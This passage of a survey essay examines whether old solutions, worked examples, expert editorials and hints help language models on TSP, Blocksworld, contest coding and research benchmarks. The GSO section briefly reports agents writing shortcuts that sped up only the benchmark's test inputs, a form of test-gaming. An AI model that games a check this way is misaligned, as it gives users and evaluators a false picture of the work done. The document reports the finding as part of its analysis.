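Without E, the best tour is A–B–C–D–A, with length 4. Inserting E between A and B adds $1 + 2 - 1 = 2$, and inserting it into any of the other three legs adds the same, so cheapest insertion produces a tour of length 6. The tour A–B–D–C–E–A has length 5, but it keeps only two of the four old legs, whereas cheapest insertion keeps three. Preserving as much of the old tour as possible is therefore a mistake here again.

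In the logistics auction, a program that relied on cheapest insertion would calculate the marginal cost of E as 2 instead of $5 - 4 = 1$, so it might lose the job.

### How much the old tour helps

Archetti and colleagues showed that adding one city to an optimal tour by cheapest insertion never gives a tour more than 3/2 times as long as the new optimum. When the same rule builds a tour from scratch, the worst-case ratio is 2. Both guarantees assume the triangle inequality, which means a direct journey is never longer than a detour.

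The 3/2 bound takes only a few steps to derive. Let $O$ be the length of the old optimum and $N$ the length of the new one. In the best new tour, let $i$ and $j$ be the cities on either side of $k$, at distances $a$ and $b$ from it. Inserting $k$ next to the nearer of the two adds at most twice the smaller distance, and so at most $a + b$. Cutting $k$ out of the best new tour leaves a tour of the old cities with length $N - a - b + d(i,j)$, which can't be less than $O$. Therefore

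$$\text{insertion tour} \le O + a + b \le N + d(i,j) \le \tfrac{3}{2}N.$$

The last step holds because a round trip through $i$ and $j$ must be at least twice as long as the distance between them.

Ausiello, Escoffier and colleagues (2005), in *Reoptimization of minimum and maximum traveling salesman's tours*, improved the guarantee to 4/3. Their method also runs Christofides' algorithm, a standard method from the 1970s that ignores the old tour, and keeps the shorter of the two results. Insertion gives a tour of length at most $N + 2L$, where $L$ is the larger of $a$ and $b$, and Christofides' algorithm gives one of at most $\tfrac{3}{2}N - L$, so insertion works well when the new city is close to its neighbours and Christofides' algorithm works well when it is far away. Three times the length of the shorter tour is at most the first bound plus twice the second, which is $4N$, so the shorter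 tour is at most $\tfrac{4}{3}N$.

Without an old tour, the best known guarantee is hardly better than 3/2. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, report that decades of work have lowered it by only about $10^{-34}$. One old optimum is therefore worth far more, in terms of guarantees, than all the progress on the general problem since the 1970s. The benefit shrinks as the instance changes more, however. For $k$ added cities, Ausiello and colleagues prove a ratio of

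$$\frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{4k+2},$$

which is 1.40 for two cities and about 1.48 for ten.

The old tour gives no such guarantee if the distances can violate the triangle inequality, as ticket prices often do. If the three distances of 2 in the example become 1,000, cheapest insertion produces a tour of length 1,004, while the shortest tour still has length 5. Ausiello and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for such distances can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the optimum, even when it is given the old optimal tour. Their proof uses a new city with short connections to only two others, like E in the example. The solver then needs a short path between those two cities that passes through all the rest, and the old tour may not contain one.

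An old tour is also less useful when good solutions are easy to find without it. For straight-line distances on a flat map, fast algorithms can get as close to the optimum as desired, according to the survey of earlier results in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026).

### What a fair test can expect

Large gains should be expected when the prompt contains a solution to the same instance and the model is free to copy it. They are also reasonable to expect when the instance has changed slightly, any good solution will do, and the old solution is easy to repair. In that second case, the unchanged copy is a poor baseline because a tour that leaves out the new city is invalid. A better baseline is the old tour with the new city added by cheapest insertion. In the five-city example, a model that returns a tour of length 6 has used the old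 tour, but no better than cheapest insertion does with four small calculations.

If a test requires the best solution to a changed instance, there is no theoretical guarantee that the old solution will help, so a model may fail even if it understood that solution. An experimenter could control for this by giving the old solution to a conventional solver and measuring how much time it saves.

NP-hardness does little to explain failure on small instances, though. A travelling salesman problem with five cities has only 12 possible tours, and a model can compare them all. NP-hardness also doesn't explain failure to find a valid Blocksworld plan when the plan need not be optimal, because putting every block on the table first always works. With several goal stacks, a model may do better by ignoring a supplied plan and using this method, since finding the best match between the old blocks and the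 new ones is harder.

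## Do worked examples and retrieved plans help with a new problem?

The solution in a prompt is often a worked example, meaning a similar problem with its plan. There is no theoretical guarantee that reusing such a plan will save work. How much the example helps a language model depends on how closely it resembles the new problem and on what it contains besides the plan.

### The same problem stated differently

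The easiest case is an example that already contains the answer. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) included several Blocksworld tests of this kind. Each prompt contained one problem with its plan, followed by a test problem. In the restatement tests, both problems had the same starting arrangement and underlying goal, but the test problem listed the parts of the goal in a different order, left some out, or gave in full a goal that the example had given only in part.

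Two other tests required a change to the plan. In one, the old plan reached the new goal partway through, so the model only had to stop early. In the other, the prompt gave a plan for the test problem and described an accident partway through carrying it out, in which the block in the robot's hand ended up on another block. The model had to plan from there. The table compares these results with those on new problems. The GPT-4 results date from 2023, and InstructGPT-3 is an older model.

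| Test problem | GPT-4 | InstructGPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same problem, goals reordered | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Same problem, some goals left out | 87.0% | 77.8% |
| Same problem, partial goal now given in full | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| Goal reached partway through the old plan | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| Old plan interrupted by an accident | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| New problem | 34.3% | 6.8% |

When the goals were only reordered or reduced, GPT-4 could have solved every problem by copying the old plan from the prompt. If its 34.3% on new problems counts as its unaided score, it closed about 65% of the gap between that score and 100% when the goals were reordered, and about 80% when some were missing. Despite this large gain, it still failed on nearly a quarter of the reordered problems.

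InstructGPT-3 could hardly plan, yet it did as well as GPT-4 on the reordered problems. It was probably just copying, because it solved exactly 467 of 600 problems in each of the two tests where copying was sure to work, and its score fell sharply when it had to stop early. A high score on a restated problem is therefore very weak evidence that a model can plan.

GPT-4 did better at replanning after an accident than at solving new problems, which may mean that it used the old plan. But the robot had already carried out part of that plan before the accident, so the replanning problems may have been easier.

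### The same procedure on a larger problem

PlanBench also includes a test where the same procedure, repeatedly adding a free block to a stack, solves both the example and the new problem. GPT-4 solved 28.2% of these, no better than its score on ordinary new problems. However, the example listed only actions, so the model had to work out the procedure.

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) wrote out the procedure in chain-of-thought prompts, where each example includes the reasoning that leads to its answer. In one set of test problems, every block started on the table and the goal was a single stack of 3 to 20 blocks. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The table shows the share of 261 such problems that each of three models solved with different prompts.

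| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Plans for assorted Blocksworld problems | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Plans for stacking problems | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Plans with the state and a reason at every step | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| General procedure: unstack everything, then build | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Narrow procedure: build one stack from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

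Bare plans hardly helped, even when they came from the same kind of problem. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse with them than with no examples. The written procedures made a much bigger difference.

In Stechly and colleagues' results, the general procedure, which works for any Blocksworld problem, gave GPT-4 most of the gain that the narrowest prompt did, and it helped Claude 3 Opus more. These figures don't really support their claim that only the narrowest prompt came close to the full improvement.

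The improvement faded as the problems grew. The examples had stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell quickly with taller ones. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns instead of learning the procedure. But as in the Tower of Hanoi, a model that had learned the procedure and made occasional slips would show the same fall in accuracy, because taller stacks take more actions. A stack of 3 blocks takes only 4, while a stack of 20 takes 38.

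Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated slips as the cause of failure by testing models on another task, simplifying long arithmetic expressions made of single-digit numbers. Every model they checked got all 118 possible single steps right, but GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions. This isn't conclusive, because in a long expression the model also has to find the right pair of brackets and copy everything else correctly. There is much less to keep track of when working out whether a coin is heads up after a series of possible flips. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on that task stayed above 90% until the problems had about 30 steps, so it had evidently learned something that carried over to longer problems.

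### More examples

Bohnet and colleagues tested how accuracy changes with the number of solved examples in the prompt, up to several hundred. On Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% with one example and 48% with 40 examples. With more than 40, its accuracy stayed level or fell. GPT-4 Turbo solved almost none with one example and peaked at 43% with 200.

The pattern was different on other tasks. In Mini-Grid, where a robot has to find its way through rooms to a particular cell, all the models kept improving, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 77% with 400 examples. In trip planning, Gemini 1.5 Pro also kept improving, while GPT-4 Turbo and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash improved at first and then got worse.

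GPT-4 Turbo's rise from almost nothing to 43% probably exaggerates how much it learned about planning from the examples. Bohnet and colleagues' prompts don't explain what the actions do. With a PlanBench prompt, which does explain them, and a single example, GPT-4 Turbo solved 32.4% of four-block problems. It may therefore have needed many of the extra examples only to learn the rules and the answer format, which a short explanation could have supplied.

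Examples closest in size to the test problem weren't always the best. On problems with 8 or 9 blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 18.4% with 70 examples of that size and 36.3% with 70 examples of 3 to 7 blocks. Gemini 1.5 Flash also scored about twice as high with the smaller examples. Bohnet and colleagues don't establish why. Long plans may be harder to learn from, or the length of 70 such examples may hurt performance. Results were mixed in Logistics, a package-delivery task. With one example in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 57.6% of problems with one or two packages if the example had three to five packages, but 35.3% if the example also had one or two.

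### Whole plans and single corrections

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, tested whether examples help more when they are chosen for their similarity to the new problem. They used a simple navigation task. The prompt included a map, drawn in text characters, of an eight-by-eight grid with two rooms joined by a doorway. The model had to write a list of moves from a cell in one room to a cell in the other.

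DeepSeek V3 solved none of these problems without examples. It solved 9% when given 20,000 characters of retrieved solutions to other problems, though one passage of the paper gives 16% for what seems to be the same test. It solved 89% when given about 2,000 characters of short corrections instead.

Kumar and Cohen's explanation is that a complete plan shows that a route works but not why each step is allowed. If a route goes north through the cell at (3,4), it shows that north is open there but not whether east or west is. A successful route contains only open moves, so the model has to infer where the walls are, and it often gets them wrong. The correction "only north and south are possible from (3,4)" directly gives the model the walls to the east and west.

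Their method builds up a list of such corrections as follows.

1. The prompt describes a planning program but leaves out its code. It names the program's functions, such as one that lists the allowed moves from a cell, and includes a few complete worked problems. The model has to write what the program would print.
2. The model attempts a training problem, and a simulator follows its plan until it meets a move that isn't allowed.
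3. The simulator works out which moves were allowed at that point. The software adds the position and the correct list to the description of the function.
4. The same thing happens with more training problems, and the corrections accumulate in the prompt.
5. For the test problems, the prompt stays fixed. The model answers in a single attempt, with no simulator to help it.

The simulator stops at the first invalid move because the rest of the plan starts from a position the agent could not have reached. Correcting later moves would mostly mean correcting consequences of the same mistake.

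Kumar and Cohen tried the method on four other tasks: a ten-by-ten maze, two tasks that used Sokoban layouts, and Blocksworld with five blocks. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a bad push may be impossible to undo. The table gives DeepSeek V3's success rate on 100 test problems per task, with a map in the prompt for every task except Blocksworld.

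| Task | 20,000 characters of retrieved plans | Program-style prompt, no corrections | Corrections from 60 training problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two rooms | 9% | 33% | 89% |
| Maze | 4% | 16% | 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 10% | 17% | 49% |
| Sokoban with one box | 15% | 13% | 20% |
| Blocksworld | 32% | 48% | 66% |

The program-style prompt alone beat the retrieved plans on every task except Sokoban with a box. It contained only a few worked problems, but they listed the allowed moves at every step. The gap between 9% and 89% in the two-room task therefore reflects both the prompt's format and the corrections, which added 56 points.

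The corrections were less useful where the solver had to look ahead. In Sokoban with a box, the share of plans that broke no rule rose from 19% to 46%, but most of those plans didn't get the box to its target. The success rate rose only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. Kumar and Cohen accept that their method mainly teaches a model which moves are legal rather than which legal moves are good.

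In every task except Blocksworld, the simulator also recorded the first move that was legal but not on a shortest route, and the software added the best moves from that position to the prompt. Some of the improvement in reaching the goal may therefore come from these hints rather than from better knowledge of where the walls are.

In the maze without a map, corrections from 60 training problems raised the success rates of all four models that Kumar and Cohen tested: from 6% to 27% for DeepSeek V3, from 2% to 30% for DeepSeek V3.1, from 1% to 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 10% to 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With further training problems, Sonnet reached 74%. Sonnet, the strongest model, gained the most percentage points, so the benefit isn't limited to weak models.

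### Was it the plans or the retrieval?

The 9% result is weaker evidence against retrieved plans because the retrieval system was crude. It compared only the distance between start and goal, so it treated two routes of equal length as equally good matches even if they had no cell in common. A system that looked for routes through the same part of the grid might have done much better. In Blocksworld, retrieved plans did help, raising success from 10% to 32%.

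All the maze problems used the same walls and differed only in their start and goal, so a correction from one problem gave information about the map that applied to all the others. A supplied solution often lacks this advantage. In the two-room grid, corrections raised success from 12% to 63% even when the prompt contained no map. This result is useful if the setting stays the same, as it might for a company that plans deliveries on the same roads every day, but it is less relevant to someone who retrieves a plan made for a different city.

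Another experiment suggests that the short format mattered more than the choice of mistakes to correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 57% of the maze problems when given the map and corrections of first errors, and 51% when given the map and correct one-step examples from random positions, a difference Kumar and Cohen found was not significant. Without the map, it solved 30% with the corrections but only 8% with the random examples, presumably because those examples often give little information about the walls that cause errors.

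Corrections also helped when they were written in ordinary English instead of the program-like format. When Kumar and Cohen added them to a standard chain-of-thought prompt, Haiku's success rate in the maze with a map rose from around 20% to around 60%. But the corrections had to be right. Haiku solved 55% when they came from the map and a simulator, but only 31% when they came from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

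Stechly and colleagues' results count against the idea that a model only needs to know why each step is allowed. One of their prompts gave that information for every action, and GPT-4 still solved only 6.9% of the stacking problems. The two tasks differ, since the rules of Blocksworld are the same everywhere and were already in the prompt, whereas each wall is a separate fact. Listing reasons may help with separate facts but add little to rules the prompt already states.

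### Larger maps and longer routes

Corrections from the ten-by-ten maze also helped on a fifteen-by-fifteen one. Kumar and Cohen report that the success rate on the larger maze rose from 9% without corrections to 49% with corrections from 120 problems on the smaller one. Because the larger maze has cells that the smaller one lacks, they suggest that the model learned general types of constraint. But the data file for the larger maze has "10x10Cutout" in its name, which may mean that the smaller maze was a piece of the larger one. If so, many corrections would have applied to both without any generalisation.

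Research on trained models separates the effect of new maps from that of longer routes more cleanly. In a shortest-path study at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, models trained on the task could find routes on new maps but failed when the routes were longer than those in training. This is consistent with the finding that demonstrated procedures worked less well on taller stacks.

But it is only indirect evidence about prompting, because training and prompting can have very different effects even on the same model. Bohnet and colleagues found that a small model, Gemini 1.0 S, solved 12.4% of Blocksworld problems with 3 to 7 blocks when given 70 examples in the prompt, and 96.3% after fine-tuning on optimal plans. The training set for problems of this size contained 25,500 examples, far more than anyone would put in a prompt.

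The fine-tuned model also did worse as problems got larger. It solved 81.6% of problems with 8 or 9 blocks, but only 34.2% of a set with 8 to 20. Fine-tuning on that larger range raised the second score to 67.0%. In Logistics, a model fine-tuned on problems with one or two packages solved 99.8% of such problems, but only 10.8% of those with three to five.

Given these results, a few short examples are unlikely to teach a model to solve much longer problems if it has no other relevant training. But a large pretrained model has usually been trained on text covering many algorithms, and an example may only need to trigger the use of one of them. A failure after narrow training therefore doesn't mean that prompting a pretrained model will fail too.

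### Examples that include wrong turns

Most worked examples go straight from the problem to a correct plan. They leave out the search a person would probably do, which involves trying moves, noticing dead ends and going back. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) includes this search in its examples. Its method, AoT+, extends Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT), whose examples also include exploration and backtracking.

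AoT+ examples regularly restate the current state, meaning the positions of all the objects, and give it a label. The label 2.1, for instance, marks the state reached by trying the second option for the first move and then the first option for the next. When the search returns to an earlier state, the model can copy that state from the text instead of working it out again from all the moves so far. Sel and colleagues had found that models using the earlier method often lost track of the state and chose actions that suited a different one.

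The table compares three kinds of example. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved with a valid plan.

| Model | Blocksworld: direct reasoning | Blocksworld: AoT | Blocksworld: AoT+ | Logistics: direct reasoning | Logistics: AoT | Logistics: AoT+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 35 | 45 | 82 | 14 | 24 | 80 |
| Claude | 43 | 66 | 82 | 27 | 41 | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 25 | 46 | 16 | 24 | 57 |
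| Llama 3.1 405B | 25 | 35 | 77 | 5 | 32 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 |

All the examples in these prompts ended in correct solutions, so the differences come from how the prompts presented those solutions. Changing the presentation raised GPT-4's score in Logistics by 66 points, more than Bohnet and colleagues gained on Blocksworld by adding hundreds of examples. The smallest Llama model benefited much less, which suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability to follow such a search.

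Examples of a random search worked about as well as examples of a search guided by human intuition. Sel and colleagues made the random examples by taking one successful attempt and four unsuccessful ones, jumping between them at random, and always finishing with the successful steps. They compared the two kinds of example on three other tasks. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the success rate was 70% with the random examples and 71% with the guided ones. The results for crosswords and creative writing were just as close.

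Since random searches did no better than guided ones, AoT+'s large improvement over AoT probably comes from restating the current state. Sel and colleagues didn't test that change separately on the planning tasks, though, and it can't be enough by itself. Stechly and colleagues' step-by-step examples also gave the full state before and after every action, without any wrong turns, and they barely helped. Their stacks were much taller than those in most Blocksworld test problems, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement may depend on combining a search with a clear record of the state.

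The examples may also have improved results by getting the models to write more before settling on a plan. GPT-4's average answer grew from 67 tokens with direct reasoning to 313 with AoT+ in Blocksworld, and from 314 to 1,727 in Logistics. Reasoning models already write long searches like these without examples, so the same prompts would probably help them much less.

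## Can a model turn a correct idea into working code?

The worked examples in planning prompts were lists of actions, the same form as the answer the model had to give. A prompt can also explain in words how to solve a problem and leave the model to write the program. The model then has to fill in everything the explanation leaves out.

### Contest problems with an expert's explanation

Programming contests suit this kind of test because the organisers often write an "editorial" for each problem, which explains the algorithm and why it works but contains no code. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 83 problems from seven university-level contests held between 2017 and 2025. Each model wrote one C++ program per problem in each of three conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem. In the second, it wrote its own explanation of how to solve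 the problem before coding from it. In the third, it received the editorial written by the problem's author or tester. A program passed only if it gave the right answer on every official test within the time and memory limits.

One problem is about seating students at a dinner. A row of $2N$ seats forms $N$ neighbouring pairs, and every computing student must share a pair with an arts student. Students can move only into an adjacent empty seat, so their order along the row never changes. The expert's explanation defines $d_i$ as the smallest number of pairs of seats that the first $i$ students need:

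$$d_i = \min \begin{cases} d_{i-2} + 1 & \text{if students } i-1 \text{ and } i \text{ can share a pair,} \\ d_{i-1} + 1 & \text{if student } i \text{ is an arts student, who can sit alone.} \end{cases}$$

The problem has a solution if $d_i$ for the last student is at most $N$. Suppose the order is computing, arts, arts, arts, computing. The first student can't sit alone, so $d_1$ is infinite. The next four values are 1, 2, 2 and 3, so three pairs of seats are enough. The program also has to print a valid arrangement. The explanation only mentions tracing back through the choices to find one, so the model has to work out how to store those choices and turn them into a row of seats.

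The table shows the average pass rates of the 19 models. The last column gives the share recovered with the expert's explanation, where a correct program scores 100%.

| Problems | No explanation | Model's own explanation | Expert's explanation | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest third | 41.3% | 43.1% | 59.9% | 32% |
| Middle third | 22.2% | 21.6% | 39.1% | 22% |
| Hardest third | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% | 9% |
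| All 83 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% | 19% |

All 19 models passed more problems with the expert's explanations than without them, with an average gain of 14.5 percentage points. But most programs still failed, and on the hardest problems the models closed only about 9% of the gap to full marks.

That 9% is an average over models that differ widely in ability. Seven of the 19 solved none of the 29 hardest problems unaided, and most of those seven did hardly better with the explanation. GPT-5 went from solving 11 of these problems to 18, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 6 to 14, recovering 39% and 35% of the gap respectively. Over all 83 problems, GPT-5's pass rate rose from 67.5% to 83.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, rising from 16.9% to 48.2%, while Llama 3.3 70B only rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. An explanation seems to help most when a model can write a program of the required difficulty but often doesn't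 find the algorithm.

### Why programs failed despite a correct explanation

Most of the failed programs ran but gave a wrong answer. Most models made this kind of error less often when given the expert's explanation. Some of the stronger models, especially the two Claude models, often ran out of time. Others, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, often produced code that didn't compile, with or without an explanation. In 91 of the 4,731 runs, the answer contained no usable C++ because the model declined to try, stopped before writing the code, or wrote it in Python. Those runs are poor evidence about whether a model can use an idea.

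A model given an expert's explanation may still fail partly at solving the problem, because it can't fill in what the expert left out. The experts wrote for contestants who know the standard techniques, and they omitted some things. One explanation describes a slow method and leaves a faster one as an exercise for the reader. Hadhoud and colleagues therefore go too far when they attribute every failure with an explanation in the prompt to implementation, on the grounds that the model already had the right algorithm.

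Two results support this reading. DeepSeek R1 passed 45.8% of the problems with its own explanations and 43.4% with the experts'. The difference is only two problems, but R1 should have done clearly better with the experts' explanations if they removed every difficulty except coding. In another experiment, three open models always did at least as well when coding from stronger models' explanations as from their own, and sometimes better than from the experts'. Models' explanations were also much longer than the experts' and spelled out more of the steps.

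Giving models their own explanations made no difference on average. It raised R1's pass rate by 16.9 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 9.6. The prompt told the model to follow the explanation exactly, so a model that had written a wrong explanation then had to write a wrong program. On the dinner problem, R1's explanation let students move anywhere, and GPT-5's paired them up too hastily from one end. According to the expert's notes, many student teams also rushed into a wrong solution of this kind.

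An experienced contestant checked 22 explanations by GPT-5 and R1 from one contest. Of the 15 correct explanations, 12 led to a program that passed, and none of the 7 wrong ones did. GPT-5 turned eight of its nine correct explanations into working programs, and R1 four of its six. In one of R1's failures, the idea was the same as the expert's, but the program was too slow because it converted a number to text every time it checked one. These success rates probably overstate the models' coding ability, because a model is more likely to find the right algorithm on easy problems, which also tend to be easier to code.

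Many of the remaining faults may be ordinary bugs that a model could fix with a little feedback. Hadhoud and colleagues let four open models revise their programs up to five times, telling them only the type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout. This raised pass rates more than revising the explanation did. The models were working from their own explanations, so an obvious next step would be to allow the same revisions when they work from an expert's explanation.

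### Reproducing improvements to a training program

Contest programs are short and are written from scratch. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts from a working program, as GPT-5 Pro did in the logistics tournament, but it also gets a description of a change known to improve that program. The program trains a small language model, GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy on a machine with eight GPUs. Volunteers competed to make the training as fast as possible, and between June 2024 and May 2025 they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3.

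Each of the 19 tasks gives the agent one record-holding program and asks it to match the next record. The agent may get no hint, or a description of the next record's changes as pseudocode, as plain text or as a short research paper. DeepSeek R1 drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}},$$

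where $t_{\text{old}}$ and $t_{\text{new}}$ are the training times of the two human programs and $t_{\text{agent}}$ is that of the agent's program. If the old program takes 10 minutes, the new one 8 and the agent's 9, the score is 50%. An agent that returns the old program unchanged scores zero.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table shows the results with hints for the search method that worked best overall. That method keeps several versions of the program, usually builds on the fastest, and sometimes tries to repair one that crashed.

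| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Short paper | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 43% | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16% | 7% | 20% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 14% | 19% | 20% |

This measure resembles the share recovered, but its zero point is the old program's performance rather than the model's unaided score. Since o3-mini scored between 0% and 20% without hints, its 46% with all three hints corresponds to a share recovered of about 33% to 46%. The gain is substantial, although the hints described exactly what to change.

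R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it tried to make the complicated changes in the hint and produced faulty code. Without a hint, it often left the program almost unchanged, which is safe but gains nothing. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the last column, where R1 received all three hints. Together they describe the same difficult changes, yet R1 scored twice as high as it did with the best single hint. With another search method, R1 scored between 6% and 9% with one hint and 40% with all three.

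Zhao and colleagues think that R1's reasoning benefits from a longer prompt. R1 may instead have had to guess less because each hint supplied details that another left out. Giving R1 three rewordings of the pseudocode would help to separate these explanations, since it would lengthen the prompt without adding information. But for o3-mini, adding text to the pseudocode usually lowered the score.

The other two models failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs crashed more and more often as the search went on, though some of those that ran were much faster than the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs crashed least often but gained little speed, probably because the model made safer changes than those in the hints.

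Missing knowledge might explain some failures. One record depends on FlexAttention, a software component released in August 2024, possibly after R1 and o3-mini's training data ended. When the researchers added an article about it, with examples of its use, to the prompt, the average score on that task fell from 9% to 7% for R1 and from 10% to 6% for o3-mini. Both scores were already very low, so the lack of improvement matters more than the fall.

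Errors also carry over from one change to the next. When o3-mini had all three hints but had to build on its own previous program instead of the human one, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human program, it recovered about 60% of the second. A model that gets one idea roughly right may therefore be unable to implement a series of them, because each new description assumes that the previous changes are in place.

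### When the reference solution lowers the score

In the speedrun, the agent could at least see a fast program and measure each change within an hour. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sets 20 longer research tasks based on published papers, such as filtering training data or designing the reward that guides a model's training. Matching the starting method scores near 0, and matching the reference solution scores near 80. The main tests hid the reference solution, but in a separate test Claude Sonnet 4 received it as a hint right after the task description and had to implement it.

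| Type of task | Without the hint | With the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss design | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Data construction | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Data filtering | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Scaffold construction | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 24.0 | 13.9 |

The hint helped in loss and reward design, where Claude would otherwise have had to discover some delicate mathematics. Loss design means choosing the quantity that training tries to minimise. The hint made results worse in the other four areas. If the reference solution is worth 80 points, the share recovered is about 14% for loss design but −18% on average over all the tasks.

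Wu and colleagues blame the model's coding ability for the lower scores with the hint. On the data tasks, Claude could score some points with a simple method. For example, agents sometimes produced "reasoning" for training data by pasting questions and answers into fixed templates. With the hint, Claude tried to copy a more elaborate procedure, and a small error in a training script could ruin the result. A better idea can therefore lower the score if the model fails to implement it and would otherwise have used a simpler method that works.

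Claude could submit several times and saw a score each time, so in principle it could have tried both and kept the better one. It didn't do this reliably. With hints, its final submissions averaged 13.9 and its best ones 16.7. Even the best ones fell well short of the 24.0 it scored without hints, so poor choice among submissions explains only a small part of the loss.

Agents may also have given up on long training jobs too early. In one run that Wu and colleagues describe, an agent stopped a training job that needed about 10 hours, although the agent had about 21 hours left. An agent that does this would fail to use a reference solution that depends on long training. With only 20 tasks in six areas, a single failed run can change an area's average a lot, so the overall drop is better evidence than the result for any one area.

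### Plans taken from human code changes

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks closer to everyday software work, drawn from 102 cases in which an expert made widely used software, such as NumPy or Pandas, run faster. The agent gets the software as it was before the change, along with a speed test. It succeeds if its version still gives correct results and runs at least 95% as fast as the expert's. Every model tested succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks in a single attempt. About 70% of Claude 4's attempts gave correct results, so the usual difficulty was making the software fast enough without breaking it.

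They then tested whether the agents mainly lacked a plan. They showed o4-mini the expert's code change and had it write five plans, each describing the strategy and what to change in which file. Agents based on o4-mini then attempted the tasks with these plans but without the expert's code. With one attempt per task, the agents succeeded on 5.7% of tasks, up from less than 4% without a plan. With five attempts per task, the plans improved the result by 9%.

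It is unclear how good the plans were, because the model that wrote them couldn't do the tasks itself and may have left out the details that made the expert's change fast. A plan written by the expert would be a fairer test, as would plans from a stronger model, given the results when models coded from each other's explanations of contest problems.

Still, the plans named the right files, which should have kept agents from working on the wrong part of the program, as they often did in the ordinary runs. The other common mistakes were in writing the code. About 60% of the tasks require changes in languages other than Python, such as C, which give more control over speed but are harder to write correctly. Given ten attempts and no plan, o4-mini solved 21.4% of the Python-only tasks and 4.0% of the rest. It often avoided the difficult code. In one case it read the relevant C files and then wrote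 a Python replacement on top of them, which could not produce the required speed. Agents also wrote shortcuts that helped only with the inputs in the speed test, or changed compiler settings on software that was already compiled for speed.

### A sensible plan that never flew

*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the problem from the 2023 Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition. The models weren't given a solution. They came up with sensible ideas themselves but failed to solve the problem. In the competition, mining ships leave Earth, place equipment on asteroids chosen from a list of 60,000, collect the material at least a year later and bring it home, all within 15 years. The score is the total mass returned. An official program checks that every ship obeys the laws of motion and the limits on thrust and fuel.

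No model scored a point in any attempt, so the researchers had specialists who had taken part in the competition write 26 criteria for a good plan, such as placing equipment early and collecting late. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked 100 plans per model against these criteria. GPT-4 Turbo's plans averaged 9.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 17.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 21.2. The study's abstract gives 17.2 as the latest level, but Claude's higher figure appears in the study's results.

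To find out why the programs failed, del Campo and colleagues ran long repair sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most serious and frequent mistake was mixing units. Astronomers often measure distance in astronomical units, each about 150 million kilometres, and a program that treats one as a kilometre gets every orbit wrong. When this made the routine that calculates a path between two positions fail, the model misdiagnosed the launch dates as too restrictive and searched a wider range, which couldn't help. It didn't print the values to find the cause. It also changed several unrelated things at once and introduced new bugs while fixing old ones.

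Some failures were trivial. The model repeatedly ended its solution file with an empty line, which crashed the official checker, and it often kept doing so after repeated error messages. One line of code in the test software could have removed the empty line. Scores of zero therefore include failures as different as impossible orbits and a formatting error.

The researchers conclude that the models' limitation is entirely in implementation. This implies that the plans were good enough, but the evidence for that is weaker. The criteria measure whether a plan mentions the right considerations, not whether it would work, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5 met only 58.5% of the criteria on coordinating a whole fleet. The scores also depend on which model is the judge. In a smaller comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave o3's plans an average of 19.6, while o3 itself gave them 13.9 and GPT-5 gave them 13.2. A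 direct test would be to have an engineer implement one of the models' plans, or to see whether a model could implement the plan of a team that did well.

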